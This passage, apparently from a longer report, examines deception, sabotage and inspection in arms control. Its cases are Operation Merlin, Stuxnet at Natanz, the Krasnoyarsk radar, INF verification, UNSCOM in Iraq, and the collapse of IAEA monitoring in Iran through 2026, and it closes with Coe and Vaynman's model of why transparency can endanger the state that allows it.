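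Much of the frightening information came from Gorbachev's own side. Soviet weapons makers had reason to exaggerate, because a strong American programme justified a larger Soviet one. Their leader, Oleg Baklanov, considered SDI a bluff and expected the Americans to waste enormous sums on it. Yonas suggests that American disinformation from the Farewell operation may also have contributed to the alarm, but he cites no document tracing a particular warning to it.

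### How the fear affected arms control

Soviet worries about missile defence made an agreement harder to reach. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would keep SDI research in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the offer. Podvig finds no sign in the documents that Moscow ever considered trading its missiles for limits on SDI. Soviet leaders thought it unsafe to cut missiles while the United States might be building a defence against them, so they were prepared to postpone reductions until it changed its position.

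By July 1987, Soviet planners had detailed and affordable plans for getting missiles past an American defence. Moscow then stopped insisting on limits to SDI and signed the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Podvig thinks the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to do so. If he is right, Moscow made the concession because it no longer believed the shield would work, and a more convincing deception would have delayed the treaty.

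Some Soviet countermeasures lasted longer than the fear that led to them. In 1990, engineers twice tested a gliding warhead designed to evade missile defences. Russia tested it again in 2004 and presented it as part of its response to a new American defence plan.

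## Flawed designs, Stuxnet and Iran's nuclear programme

After the Cold War, American intelligence tried similar methods on Iran. In 2000 the CIA passed Iranian officials plans, containing deliberate mistakes, for part of a nuclear weapon. Several years later, secret software called Stuxnet broke machines at Iran's main uranium plant while the operators' instruments showed nothing wrong. Iran says its nuclear programme is entirely peaceful, but American and Israeli officials feared Iran would be able to build a bomb before diplomacy could stop it. Because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were counting Iran's machines, Stuxnet is easier to assess than the Cold War deceptions, though analysts still disagree about whether it slowed Iran down.

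### Operation Merlin

The *New York Times* reporter James Risen revealed the attempt to pass on flawed designs, called Operation Merlin, in his 2006 book *State of War*. More details emerged in 2015, when the American government tried Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, for leaking the story to Risen. DW reported that prosecutors acknowledged they had no direct evidence against Sterling, but the jury convicted him on circumstantial evidence. He was sentenced to three and a half years in prison.

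The CIA began work on the operation in the summer of 1996, according to testimony reported in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Leak Trial of CIA Whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling*. Reconstructing a working design from information a Russian source had supplied took nine months. An American nuclear laboratory spent another eight months adding flaws and testing them, and a group of experts then reviewed the altered plans. The CIA hoped Iran would waste years on parts that could never work.

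The courier, code-named Merlin, was a Russian nuclear engineer who had emigrated to the United States. In early 2000 he carried the plans to Vienna, where he had trouble finding the Iranians' address, according to AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial*.

Risen reported that the Russian noticed a flaw in the plans immediately, which suggests that Iranian engineers could have noticed it too. *CIA Found No Magic in Operation Merlin* (Porter, 2015) describes how the prosecution hoped to disprove this with CIA witnesses and declassified cables. But *Government Calls Three Former and Current CIA Officers to Testify*, from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, reports that one CIA officer gave contradictory evidence about what the Russian knew of the plans. Both accounts come from critics of the prosecution, though the officer was a government witness.

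The plans might have helped Iran even if the flaws were hard to find. The laboratory had started from a design that worked, so much of what the CIA handed over was presumably accurate, and engineers who suspected a trick could have looked for the parts worth keeping. In response to such criticism, a CIA officer testified at the trial that "we did this very carefully". However, the laboratory finished its tests more than two years before the delivery, and by 2000 Iran's engineers might have been able to overcome a flaw that would have defeated them as beginners in 1997.

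Porter writes that the Iranians never replied. The CIA therefore lacked even the hints that the FBI got from Sergeant Cassidy's Soviet handlers, and there is no public evidence that Merlin wasted Iranian effort or helped Iran.

Merlin also raised doubts about the evidence against Iran. The IAEA relies partly on intelligence from its member states, including documents said to come from Iran's weapons work. An expert writing on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) thought one document sounded "awfully similar" to the Merlin plans. After the trial, two diplomats told Bloomberg that inspectors would probably review the intelligence they had received about Iran, according to emptywheel's *What Was the CIA Really Doing with Merlin by 2003?* (2015).

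Neither report shows that a CIA forgery ended up in the inspectors' files. But once the CIA had admitted to planting false nuclear plans in Iran, inspectors had to consider who had written any suspicious document found there. The admission also let Iran plausibly claim that genuine evidence was forged.

### Failures meant to look ordinary

Stuxnet attacked centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at great speed to concentrate the type that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations use low-enriched uranium, while weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. Iran's first centrifuge, the IR-1, was a copy of a Pakistani model and often broke.

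The journalist David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that the United States and Israel had created the software in a campaign called Olympic Games. He wrote that the campaign began under President George W. Bush in 2006 and that President Obama sped it up. Bush reportedly believed that sabotage was the only way to keep Israel from bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Neither government has acknowledged the operation.

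Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant while the operators saw normal readings. If the deception worked, Iranian engineers would blame bad parts, poor assembly or one another. Jeff Landale and Sascha Meinrath write in *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, that the false data repeatedly interrupted enrichment while the Iranians searched for the cause. That is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Albright and Stricker noted in *Iran’s Nuclear Setbacks* in early 2011 that there were "no first-hand accounts" of the covert campaign, and Iran has not published records of what its engineers thought.

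The need to stay hidden also limited the damage. About 10 per cent of IR-1 centrifuges failed each year without sabotage, so a few more breakages might not have aroused suspicion, but the collapse of the whole plant would have.

Security researchers identified the software in the summer of 2010, after it had spread to computers far from Natanz. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that an attack had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that vigilance had prevented any harm, but both men had reason to play down the damage.

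### A thousand broken centrifuges

*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) gives the best-known estimate of the damage, based on the IAEA's quarterly reports. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009, its peak up to then. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them.

Most of the visible trouble was in one section of the plant, which held 2,952 centrifuges in 18 groups. Twelve groups were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By the February 2010 report, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups. Six were still out of use in August 2010.

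At the usual failure rate, a plant of that size would lose about 220 centrifuges in three months. If Natanz lost 1,000 in roughly that time, the usual rate would not account for nearly 800 of them. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but not a proven one. A batch of badly made centrifuges could have failed together, although it would be odd for them to run for months first. The researchers also could not confirm that Natanz contained the equipment the software was written to attack.

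The loss seemed more serious because Iran was short of materials. Albright and Stricker estimated that it could build only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges in total. It already had about 9,000 in place, and some 2,000 had broken since 2007, so every further loss brought it closer to the limit. The estimate was too low, as Iran had installed about 18,000 IR-1s by late 2013.

Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, used the inspectors' data to reach the opposite view. She wrote in the *RUSI Journal* that the plant's performance improved every year, even while Stuxnet was supposedly destroying it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* quotes her conclusion that "there was no setback during that period". She also argued that the attack was "of net benefit to Iran" if its government wanted a bomb. She reasoned that it had exposed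 weaknesses Iran could then fix, and had persuaded the rest of the world that the programme was in trouble, so Iran could advance with less attention.

Intelligence agencies objected that Stuxnet had undoubtedly slowed production, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013). They may have had evidence that Barzashka lacked, though some may also have been defending their own operation.

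### Why the same figures support both verdicts

The inspectors recorded several things at once, and the results point in different directions.

| What analysts drew from the inspectors' reports | Change | Verdict it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges replaced, late 2009 or early 2010 | About 1,000 | Serious damage |
| Groups disconnected in the worst-hit section | From 0 to 11 of 18 | Serious damage |
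| Rate of low-enriched uranium production, November 2009 to February 2010 | Rose significantly | No setback |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium by late 2010 | From about 4,000 to about 5,000 | No setback |
| Uranium gas used for each unit of output, February to August 2010 | Rose | Poor performance, cause unknown |

Many of Iran's centrifuges were not producing anything, so output could rise even as 1,000 of them broke. In the worst-hit section, six groups of centrifuges were enriching uranium in both November 2009 and February 2010. The breakages therefore seem to have mainly affected machines that were already idle. The earlier decline from twelve working groups to six probably reduced Iran's uranium output more than the breakages did, but nobody has shown that Stuxnet caused that decline. Iran could also replace broken machines quickly, so the inspectors, who counted them quarterly, may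 have missed some of the failures.

The larger disagreement is about what would have happened without the attack. If a plant was on course to raise its output from 100 units to 150 but reached only 120, its output grew by 20 units but fell 30 short of what it would have been. Barzashka compares output with its past level, though she grants that it might otherwise have grown faster. Albright and colleagues point out that output was far below what the IR-1 centrifuges were designed to achieve, but much of that shortfall would have existed anyway because the IR-1 had always performed badly.

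The figures best fit a disruption that lasted months and affected part of the plant. They do not support the security company Kaspersky Lab's suggestion that Stuxnet may have set Iran back by five years or more. They also do not show that the attack helped Iran overall, since the programme was already growing beforehand and its later growth may have been unrelated.

### Cost, difficulty and restraint

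Stuxnet was the first computer attack known to have caused physical damage across a border, and some people now cite it as a precedent for sabotaging rival AI projects. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that Stuxnet was so complex that only a capable state could have managed it, and that it gave only a marginal advantage. His argument challenges the view of many commentators that computer attacks would let weak states threaten strong ones cheaply and anonymously.

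Details in the report by Albright and colleagues support his view that such an attack is hard to invent. If Natanz was the target, the attackers must have known things about its equipment that the IAEA, which inspected the plant regularly, did not. But an attack can be easier to copy than to invent, and Landale and Meinrath worry more about what happens after one. They note that a computer weapon requires no large industrial base and that using one helps to spread it. Albright and colleagues also warned that hostile countries might feel justified in attacking American facilities, perhaps with a modified version of the same software.

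Lindsay also finds that states are most attracted to computer attacks when fear of retaliation already deters them from attacking openly. They may then prefer sabotage because it is limited and deniable. This complicates the claim that Stuxnet prevented a war. If fear of the consequences was already restraining Israel, it might not have bombed Iran even without the sabotage. Bush evidently thought otherwise, and no public record settles what Israel would have done.

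### Did it buy time for diplomacy?

Albright and Stricker made the simplest argument for sabotage in early 2011, writing that Iran's setbacks would provide "more time for diplomacy" and make military strikes less imminent. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit enrichment and accept closer inspection, and in return the UN suspended its sanctions. Landale and Meinrath think Stuxnet did great harm elsewhere, but they see strong reasons to believe that it delayed Iran long enough for negotiators to succeed. They add that nobody will know until governments declassify the relevant documents.

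The dates do not fit well with a purely technical delay. Iran and the other powers reached their first interim agreement in November 2013, more than three years after the breakages. By then Iran had about twice as many centrifuges as at the 2009 peak and was enriching some of its uranium to a higher level. Iran had made up for any production lost to Stuxnet before the agreement was reached.

A better version of the argument is that reports of delay made Israel more willing to wait. In January 2011 Meir Dagan, who had just retired as head of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, reportedly said that malfunctions had delayed Iran and that it could not build a bomb before 2015. He later qualified this, and Israel's security officials disagreed about it. But an Israeli government that believed in a long delay had less reason to bomb Iran. The exaggerated reports of damage that Barzashka thinks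 helped Iran may therefore also have helped to prevent a war, in which case what Israelis believed about the centrifuges mattered more than how many had broken.

The 2015 agreement reduced the programme far more than Stuxnet did. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, removing roughly thirteen for every one that Stuxnet may have destroyed. Inspectors could also confirm that the removed machines were in storage, whereas neither side could be sure how much damage Stuxnet had done. The heavy economic sanctions of the same years are a simpler explanation than sabotage for Iran's willingness to negotiate, though defenders of sabotage can argue that it added to the pressure.

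### Did it harden the programme?

Barzashka argued that Stuxnet made Iran more careful about protecting its facilities, which would make later attacks harder. She also thought it made a diplomatic solution more difficult. The 2015 agreement counts against the second claim, at least in its strongest form.

Some of the hardening also began before Stuxnet became public in 2010, so the exposure cannot have caused it. In 2009 the world learned that Iran had been secretly building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. Shortly afterwards Iran announced ten more plants and said it would not notify the IAEA of them until they were nearly finished. Iranian leaders had heard threats of air strikes for years, which was reason enough to scatter and bury their plants.

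Events after the agreement give the hardening argument more support. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018 and restored American sanctions, and the next year Iran began to exceed its limits. A new series of attacks followed, which Iran blamed on Israel:

- In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz.
- In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist. Within a week Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered more enrichment and less access for inspectors.
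- In April 2021 sabotage cut the power at Natanz. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level yet.
- In June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and with it some of the IAEA's cameras.

Iran had other motives for each step. It wanted relief from American sanctions, and a larger programme gave it more to trade. Still, Iranian politicians who wanted to enrich further could present the attacks as a reason to do so immediately, much as Americans who wanted more missiles had cited Khrushchev's boasts.

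The attack in Karaj caused the most direct harm to inspection. Iran removed the remaining cameras and kept the IAEA from replacing them for months. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs might have used the cameras. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the idea absurd, and Iran produced no public evidence for it. But a government that has suffered years of secret attacks can easily persuade its people that foreign cameras are dangerous, and this suspicion also gives it an excuse to remove them if it has something to hide.

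Relations were also poor for reasons unrelated to sabotage. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi* reported that Grossi complained of an impasse in 2024. Iran had barred enrichment experts from the inspection team and had for years failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect that the traces are evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003.

### From sabotage to war

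If sabotage was meant to make bombing unnecessary, it eventually failed. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its obligations to inspectors. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined during the 12-day war that followed. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. Defenders of sabotage can point out that the strikes came about fifteen years after Stuxnet, and that the delay was valuable in itself. But by then Iran was much closer to a bomb than it had been in 2010.

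Bombing disrupted inspections far more than sabotage had. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025 under a new law, because the agency had failed to condemn the attacks and because of safety concerns. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections (IAEA, 2025). The UN restored its old sanctions later that month. The IAEA reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones.

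A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Inspections briefly looked possible again in June, when the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) describes the 14-point document. Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could come only after a final agreement, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Fighting resumed within weeks, and Iran accuses the United States of breaking the memorandum.

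On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new penalties, so action by the council is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iranian officials said afterwards that they would accept inspections again as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

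Iran disagrees with Britain, France, Germany and the United States about whether inspection is possible. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) argues for Iran that no country can open its facilities while attacks and threats continue, and points out that the IAEA itself withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Farrey (2026), speaking for the four Western governments, replies in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors away. In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under threat of attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

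Najafi blames the collapse of inspection on the bombing of 2025 and 2026. He calls the agency's reporting "politically influenced", but he does not mention Stuxnet, Merlin or any other covert operation. Sabotage had already given Iran grounds for suspicion, and the agency had lost some of its cameras because of the attack in Karaj, but inspectors were still working in Iran until the bombing. The collapse should therefore not be treated as a delayed result of the 2009 computer attack.

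The collapse has left a dangerous gap in what outsiders know about Iran's enriched uranium. By the IAEA's count, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Grossi has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further and chose to build them. In February 2026 his agency could not say how large the stockpile was or where it was (PBS, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). The uranium was still unaccounted for on 19 November, when Murphy reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

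Inspectors are also worried about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, the day before the first Israeli strikes, and has never let them see it. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Farrey complains that Iran has not told the agency exactly where the plant is. Iran may be withholding the location because it is secretly enriching uranium there, or only because it fears its enemies would bomb any site it disclosed to inspectors.

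## Cheating and inspection in arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union deceived each other about missiles, nerve agents and germs for decades while signing treaties to limit their weapons. They could do this without trusting each other because they first agreed not to hide certain weapons from each other's satellites, and later let each other's inspectors into missile bases and factories. The United Nations (UN) tried to disarm Iraq by inspection after 1991, but the effort ended in a war over weapons that no longer existed.

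### Rules against hiding from satellites

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It limited each side's defences against long-range missiles to two areas, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. The two governments cut the limit to one area in 1974.

The treaty provided for no inspections. Each side would check on the other with its own "national technical means of verification", mainly satellites. In Article XII both sides promised not to interfere with these and "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". For example, neither could blind a passing satellite or build a roof over a launcher just to hide it. But the two sides didn't have to change their existing building practices, so a country that already did much of its construction under cover could continue to do so.

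These rules still allowed most kinds of deception, such as boasts by Soviet leaders or false documents passed on by American agents. The ban covered only concealment that kept the other side from checking compliance with the treaty's limits. The treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could raise ambiguous activities or accidental interference before either side had to call them cheating.

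In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) credit better satellites for the success of the talks that led to the 1972 agreements. Similar talks on a freeze failed in 1964, when neither side could yet watch the other well enough from space.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

A national missile defence needs very large radars, so the treaty restricted those too. Article VI allowed each party to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border can give warning of an attack, but it is less useful for guiding interceptors that defend the interior.

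In 1983 American intelligence detected a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report in the CIA's files, it was 479 feet long and stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia. It faced north-east, across Soviet territory. Experts thought it could help direct a defence of Soviet missile fields, and the Reagan administration called it "almost certainly" a violation of the ABM treaty.

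Moscow could not deny that the radar at Krasnoyarsk existed, so it lied about its purpose. Soviet officials said it tracked objects in space, which would have exempted it from the rule on early warning, but they knew this was false. The National Security Archive (2010) has published Kremlin papers from the journalist David Hoffman's research. In a note of 24 December 1986, Vitalii Kataev, the adviser whose papers also record the Soviet response to SDI, acknowledged that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced inward. Another internal paper, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, made a counter-charge about a new American radar at Thule in Greenland. That complaint had some basis in the treaty's wording, since Greenland is not American territory, but it did not make the Krasnoyarsk radar legal.

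The dispute peaked at a review of the treaty in August 1988, where the American delegation had instructions to get the radar dismantled, as the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* shows. Over a private lunch, the Soviet official Viktor Karpov conceded that the radar was in the wrong place and offered to remove everything except its space-tracking functions, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Americans wanted the whole radar removed, and the meeting ended without agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported the US statement that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union levelled the site.

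That October Mikhail Gorbachev offered to turn the radar into an international space research centre. A year later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was "an open violation of ABM" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). The Soviet government announced that it would demolish the station.

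The Soviet admission did not restore confidence immediately. Within weeks, Fisher (1989) used it in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* to argue that Moscow should also confess to its own missile-defence programme. His argument had some basis, since Soviet work on such defences began before Reagan's. The Soviet government was also still hiding its biological weapons programme when Shevardnadze said its policy was to acknowledge mistakes instead of concealing them.

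The radar did limited damage to other negotiations. It wrecked a treaty review and gave opponents of arms control an excellent example to cite, but the two countries signed a major missile treaty in December 1987 while the radar was still standing.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Krasnoyarsk is a counter-example. Ruhle, a NATO official, takes it as proof that steady pressure can succeed when a government refuses to be misled by denials. But the pressure took six years to work, and the violation was a building that nobody could move or hide. A less visible violation would have been much easier to deny.

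### Counting missiles on the ground

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not count these missiles reliably because many were on mobile launchers, which could move at night, so each side needed inspectors on the other's territory.

When talks began in 1980, the Americans proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviets refused because they believed inspectors would study the weaknesses of Soviet weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology, radar and industrial methods. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections.

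After 1985 both sides compromised. The Americans proposed permanent monitoring at only one Soviet missile factory. They designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. By July 1987 they had agreed in principle to exchange data, let the other side watch missiles being destroyed, and open missile sites to inspection, according to the Defense Department.

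The checking had several parts:

1. Each side declared its missiles and where they were.
2. Inspectors visited the declared sites to compare the figures with what they found.
3. Inspectors watched the other side destroy the missiles.
4. Further visits confirmed that closed sites stayed closed, and inspectors kept a permanent watch at Votkinsk in Russia and at Magna, Utah.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the parties also agreed to open the roofs of some missile shelters so that the interiors were visible to satellites. Inspectors had remarkably complete access at the destruction sites. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie recalls leading the American team that watched the first Soviet missile destroyed under the treaty. When a rainstorm interrupted the measurements, several of his inspectors sheltered inside the missile's canister.

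By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Federation of American Scientists reports that 1,846 of them were Soviet, more than twice the American share. The Soviet missiles included 654 SS-20s, which had worried Western Europe most. The Federation also reports that American inspectors carried out 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams.

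The American On-Site Inspection Agency used the slogan "Trust but Verify", though the treaty required very little trust. Inspectors were about to count the missiles, so a false declaration was risky and a boast like Khrushchev's would have been pointless. The Americans accepted the risk that Moscow would still hide some missiles elsewhere because the inspections were good enough to make serious cheating unattractive.

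Later agreements on long-range nuclear weapons and conventional forces followed the treaty's example, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The inspections ended in 2001 as planned, and the treaty has since collapsed.

### Why Iraq's true denials failed

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres (Tucker, in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*). Economic sanctions would remain until Iraq complied. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected Iraq together with the IAEA.

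The fullest account of Iraq's side is a report (CIA, 2004) by Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM who led the search for weapons after the American invasion of 2003. He writes that Iraq first tried to hide its weapons in 1991, but inspectors caught it. That summer Saddam Hussein had the remaining stocks destroyed in secret, hoping to argue that he had complied. His government kept some production capacity that it could pass off as civilian, and it denied ever having had biological weapons.

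Iraq also secretly destroyed the evidence, which made its later claims almost impossible to prove. In 1995 it partly admitted the biological programme. Within weeks Saddam's son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq had to reveal much more. Saddam then ordered his officials to cooperate fully, though the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma* notes that they still behaved as if they had something to hide.

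In 2006 the CIA reviewed its own mistakes and concluded that Iraq's statements had become mostly true by late 1995 (National Security Archive, 2013). Its analysts had not believed them because they were used to what they called "cheat and retreat", in which Iraq denied everything and then admitted only what inspectors had already found. Each new admission therefore seemed to hide another lie. Even genuine but clumsy moves towards openness seemed to confirm that Iraq was good at hiding things, according to passages published by Time.

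*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains that each new Iraqi disclosure proved earlier statements false and made the Security Council less likely to lift the sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. Iraq also had less and less reason to expect a reward for honesty. *Sanctions with Inspectors* rates the credibility of the promised sanctions relief as high in 1991 and low from 1996 to 1998.

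In 1998 UNSCOM reported evidence that Iraq had loaded the nerve agent VX into missile warheads, contrary to its declarations. Iraq decided it would never satisfy the inspectors and stopped cooperating fully in August. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British bombing. When Iraq accepted a new UN inspection body, UNMOVIC, in 2002, it no longer had a weapons programme to give up. That year, the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* cited the "duplicity, and deception" of the 1990s as a warning against letting Saddam set the terms of inspection again. American forces invaded in March 2003 and found no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons, as The Foreign Service Journal (2010) records.

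*Regime Strategic Intent* (CIA, 2004), another part of Duelfer's report, concludes that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. American analysts therefore had good reason to worry about his intentions, even though they were wrong about which weapons he had. Disbelief was also only one cause of the war. A British government memorandum from July 2002 recorded that Washington already saw military action as inevitable and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". A better record of honesty might not have saved Saddam, though it would have weakened the public case for invading.

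Saddam told American interrogators that he had left it unclear what weapons he had to deter Iran. If so, a bluff aimed at Iran convinced the United States. But he was a prisoner concerned about his place in history, and Coe and Vaynman cite research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence to support the story. Koblentz instead emphasises Saddam's fear of the inspections themselves.

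### Spies among the inspectors

While the UN was inspecting Iraq, the United States was secretly helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

In Iraq, the most useful inspections were also the most threatening to the regime. The Special Security Organization both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved such places. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

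Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might be worried about his safety. Duelfer calls the collision between inspectors and bodyguards "obvious and unavoidable" if both fully pursued their aims. His neutrality is in dispute. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) repeats an officer's claim to have intercepted conversations in which Duelfer, while working for the UN, discussed American plans to remove Saddam. This remains an allegation by a critic of his report.

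Letting inspectors work with intelligence agencies can be justified when a government is skilled at hiding weapons, because inspectors need to know where to look and spies may be the only people who can tell them. That argument does not extend to helping a coup, which also made the inspections in Iraq less informative. Once Iraq could plausibly fear assassination, its refusal to let inspectors into a site no longer showed that it was hiding weapons there.

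### Why transparency can threaten the state that allows it

Coe and Vaynman argue that the same problem explains why arms control is so rare. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another wants to stop it. A deal can last only if monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces.

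The first condition, in slightly simplified notation, is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is how much the states value the next period compared with the present one, λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a failed attempt. S is what the deal saves by avoiding conflict or an arms race, G is what the cheater gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheater expects to lose when the deal collapses, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

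Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ is 0.99, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the other state needs to detect 11 per cent of failed attempts. It needs to detect 37 per cent if the chance of success is 20 per cent, and 71 per cent if the chance is 30 per cent. A technology that a rival can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

If inspectors could learn only whether a state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because each side could allow more access until the other was satisfied. But inspectors also learn where military assets are, how well they are guarded and how strong the country is. When these secrets are hard to separate from what inspectors need to see, there may be no level of access that reveals enough for one side and is safe enough for the other.

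Coe and Vaynman find the same difficulty between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. They never agreed to limit air and land forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain objected partly because inspectors would notice that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Khrushchev had a similar reason to reject inspection in the 1950s, because it could have revealed that the Soviet Union was weaker than it appeared.

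The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but the danger of inspection did not necessarily cause that much of it. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents would have less to object to if a government could offer them safe and thorough inspections. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be willing to make a deal.

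Coe and Vaynman conclude that the Iraq war would have been avoided if inspections had not endangered Saddam. They are probably too confident, given that American law had supported his removal since 1998 and Washington seemed set on war by mid-2002. Their explanation of why he blocked inspectors is more convincing.

### How past sabotage makes openness more dangerous

The model includes no history of sabotage, but it suggests that deception on both sides can turn a possible deal into one that neither will accept. A state that has suffered secret attacks has reason to think its rival will use whatever inspectors learn to plan another, so it will permit less access than before. If the rival has caught that state lying, it will trust its own satellites and spies less and demand more access.

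Attacks can also make a country physically harder to inspect. An Iraqi minister asked in 1994, "Why do you Americans always attack buildings?" The Iraqis had noticed that American analysts looked for suspicious buildings in satellite photographs and that the United States then bombed them. According to Duelfer, they responded by moving important equipment out of such buildings and scattering it. This protected the equipment but made it harder to verify what Iraq had.

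Neutral inspectors who report only whether a country is keeping the agreement could be a remedy, but only if the host believes that no government has placed its own people among them. UNSCOM gave later hosts a reason to doubt this. Iranian officials could exploit a similar doubt when they suggested that saboteurs had used the IAEA's cameras.

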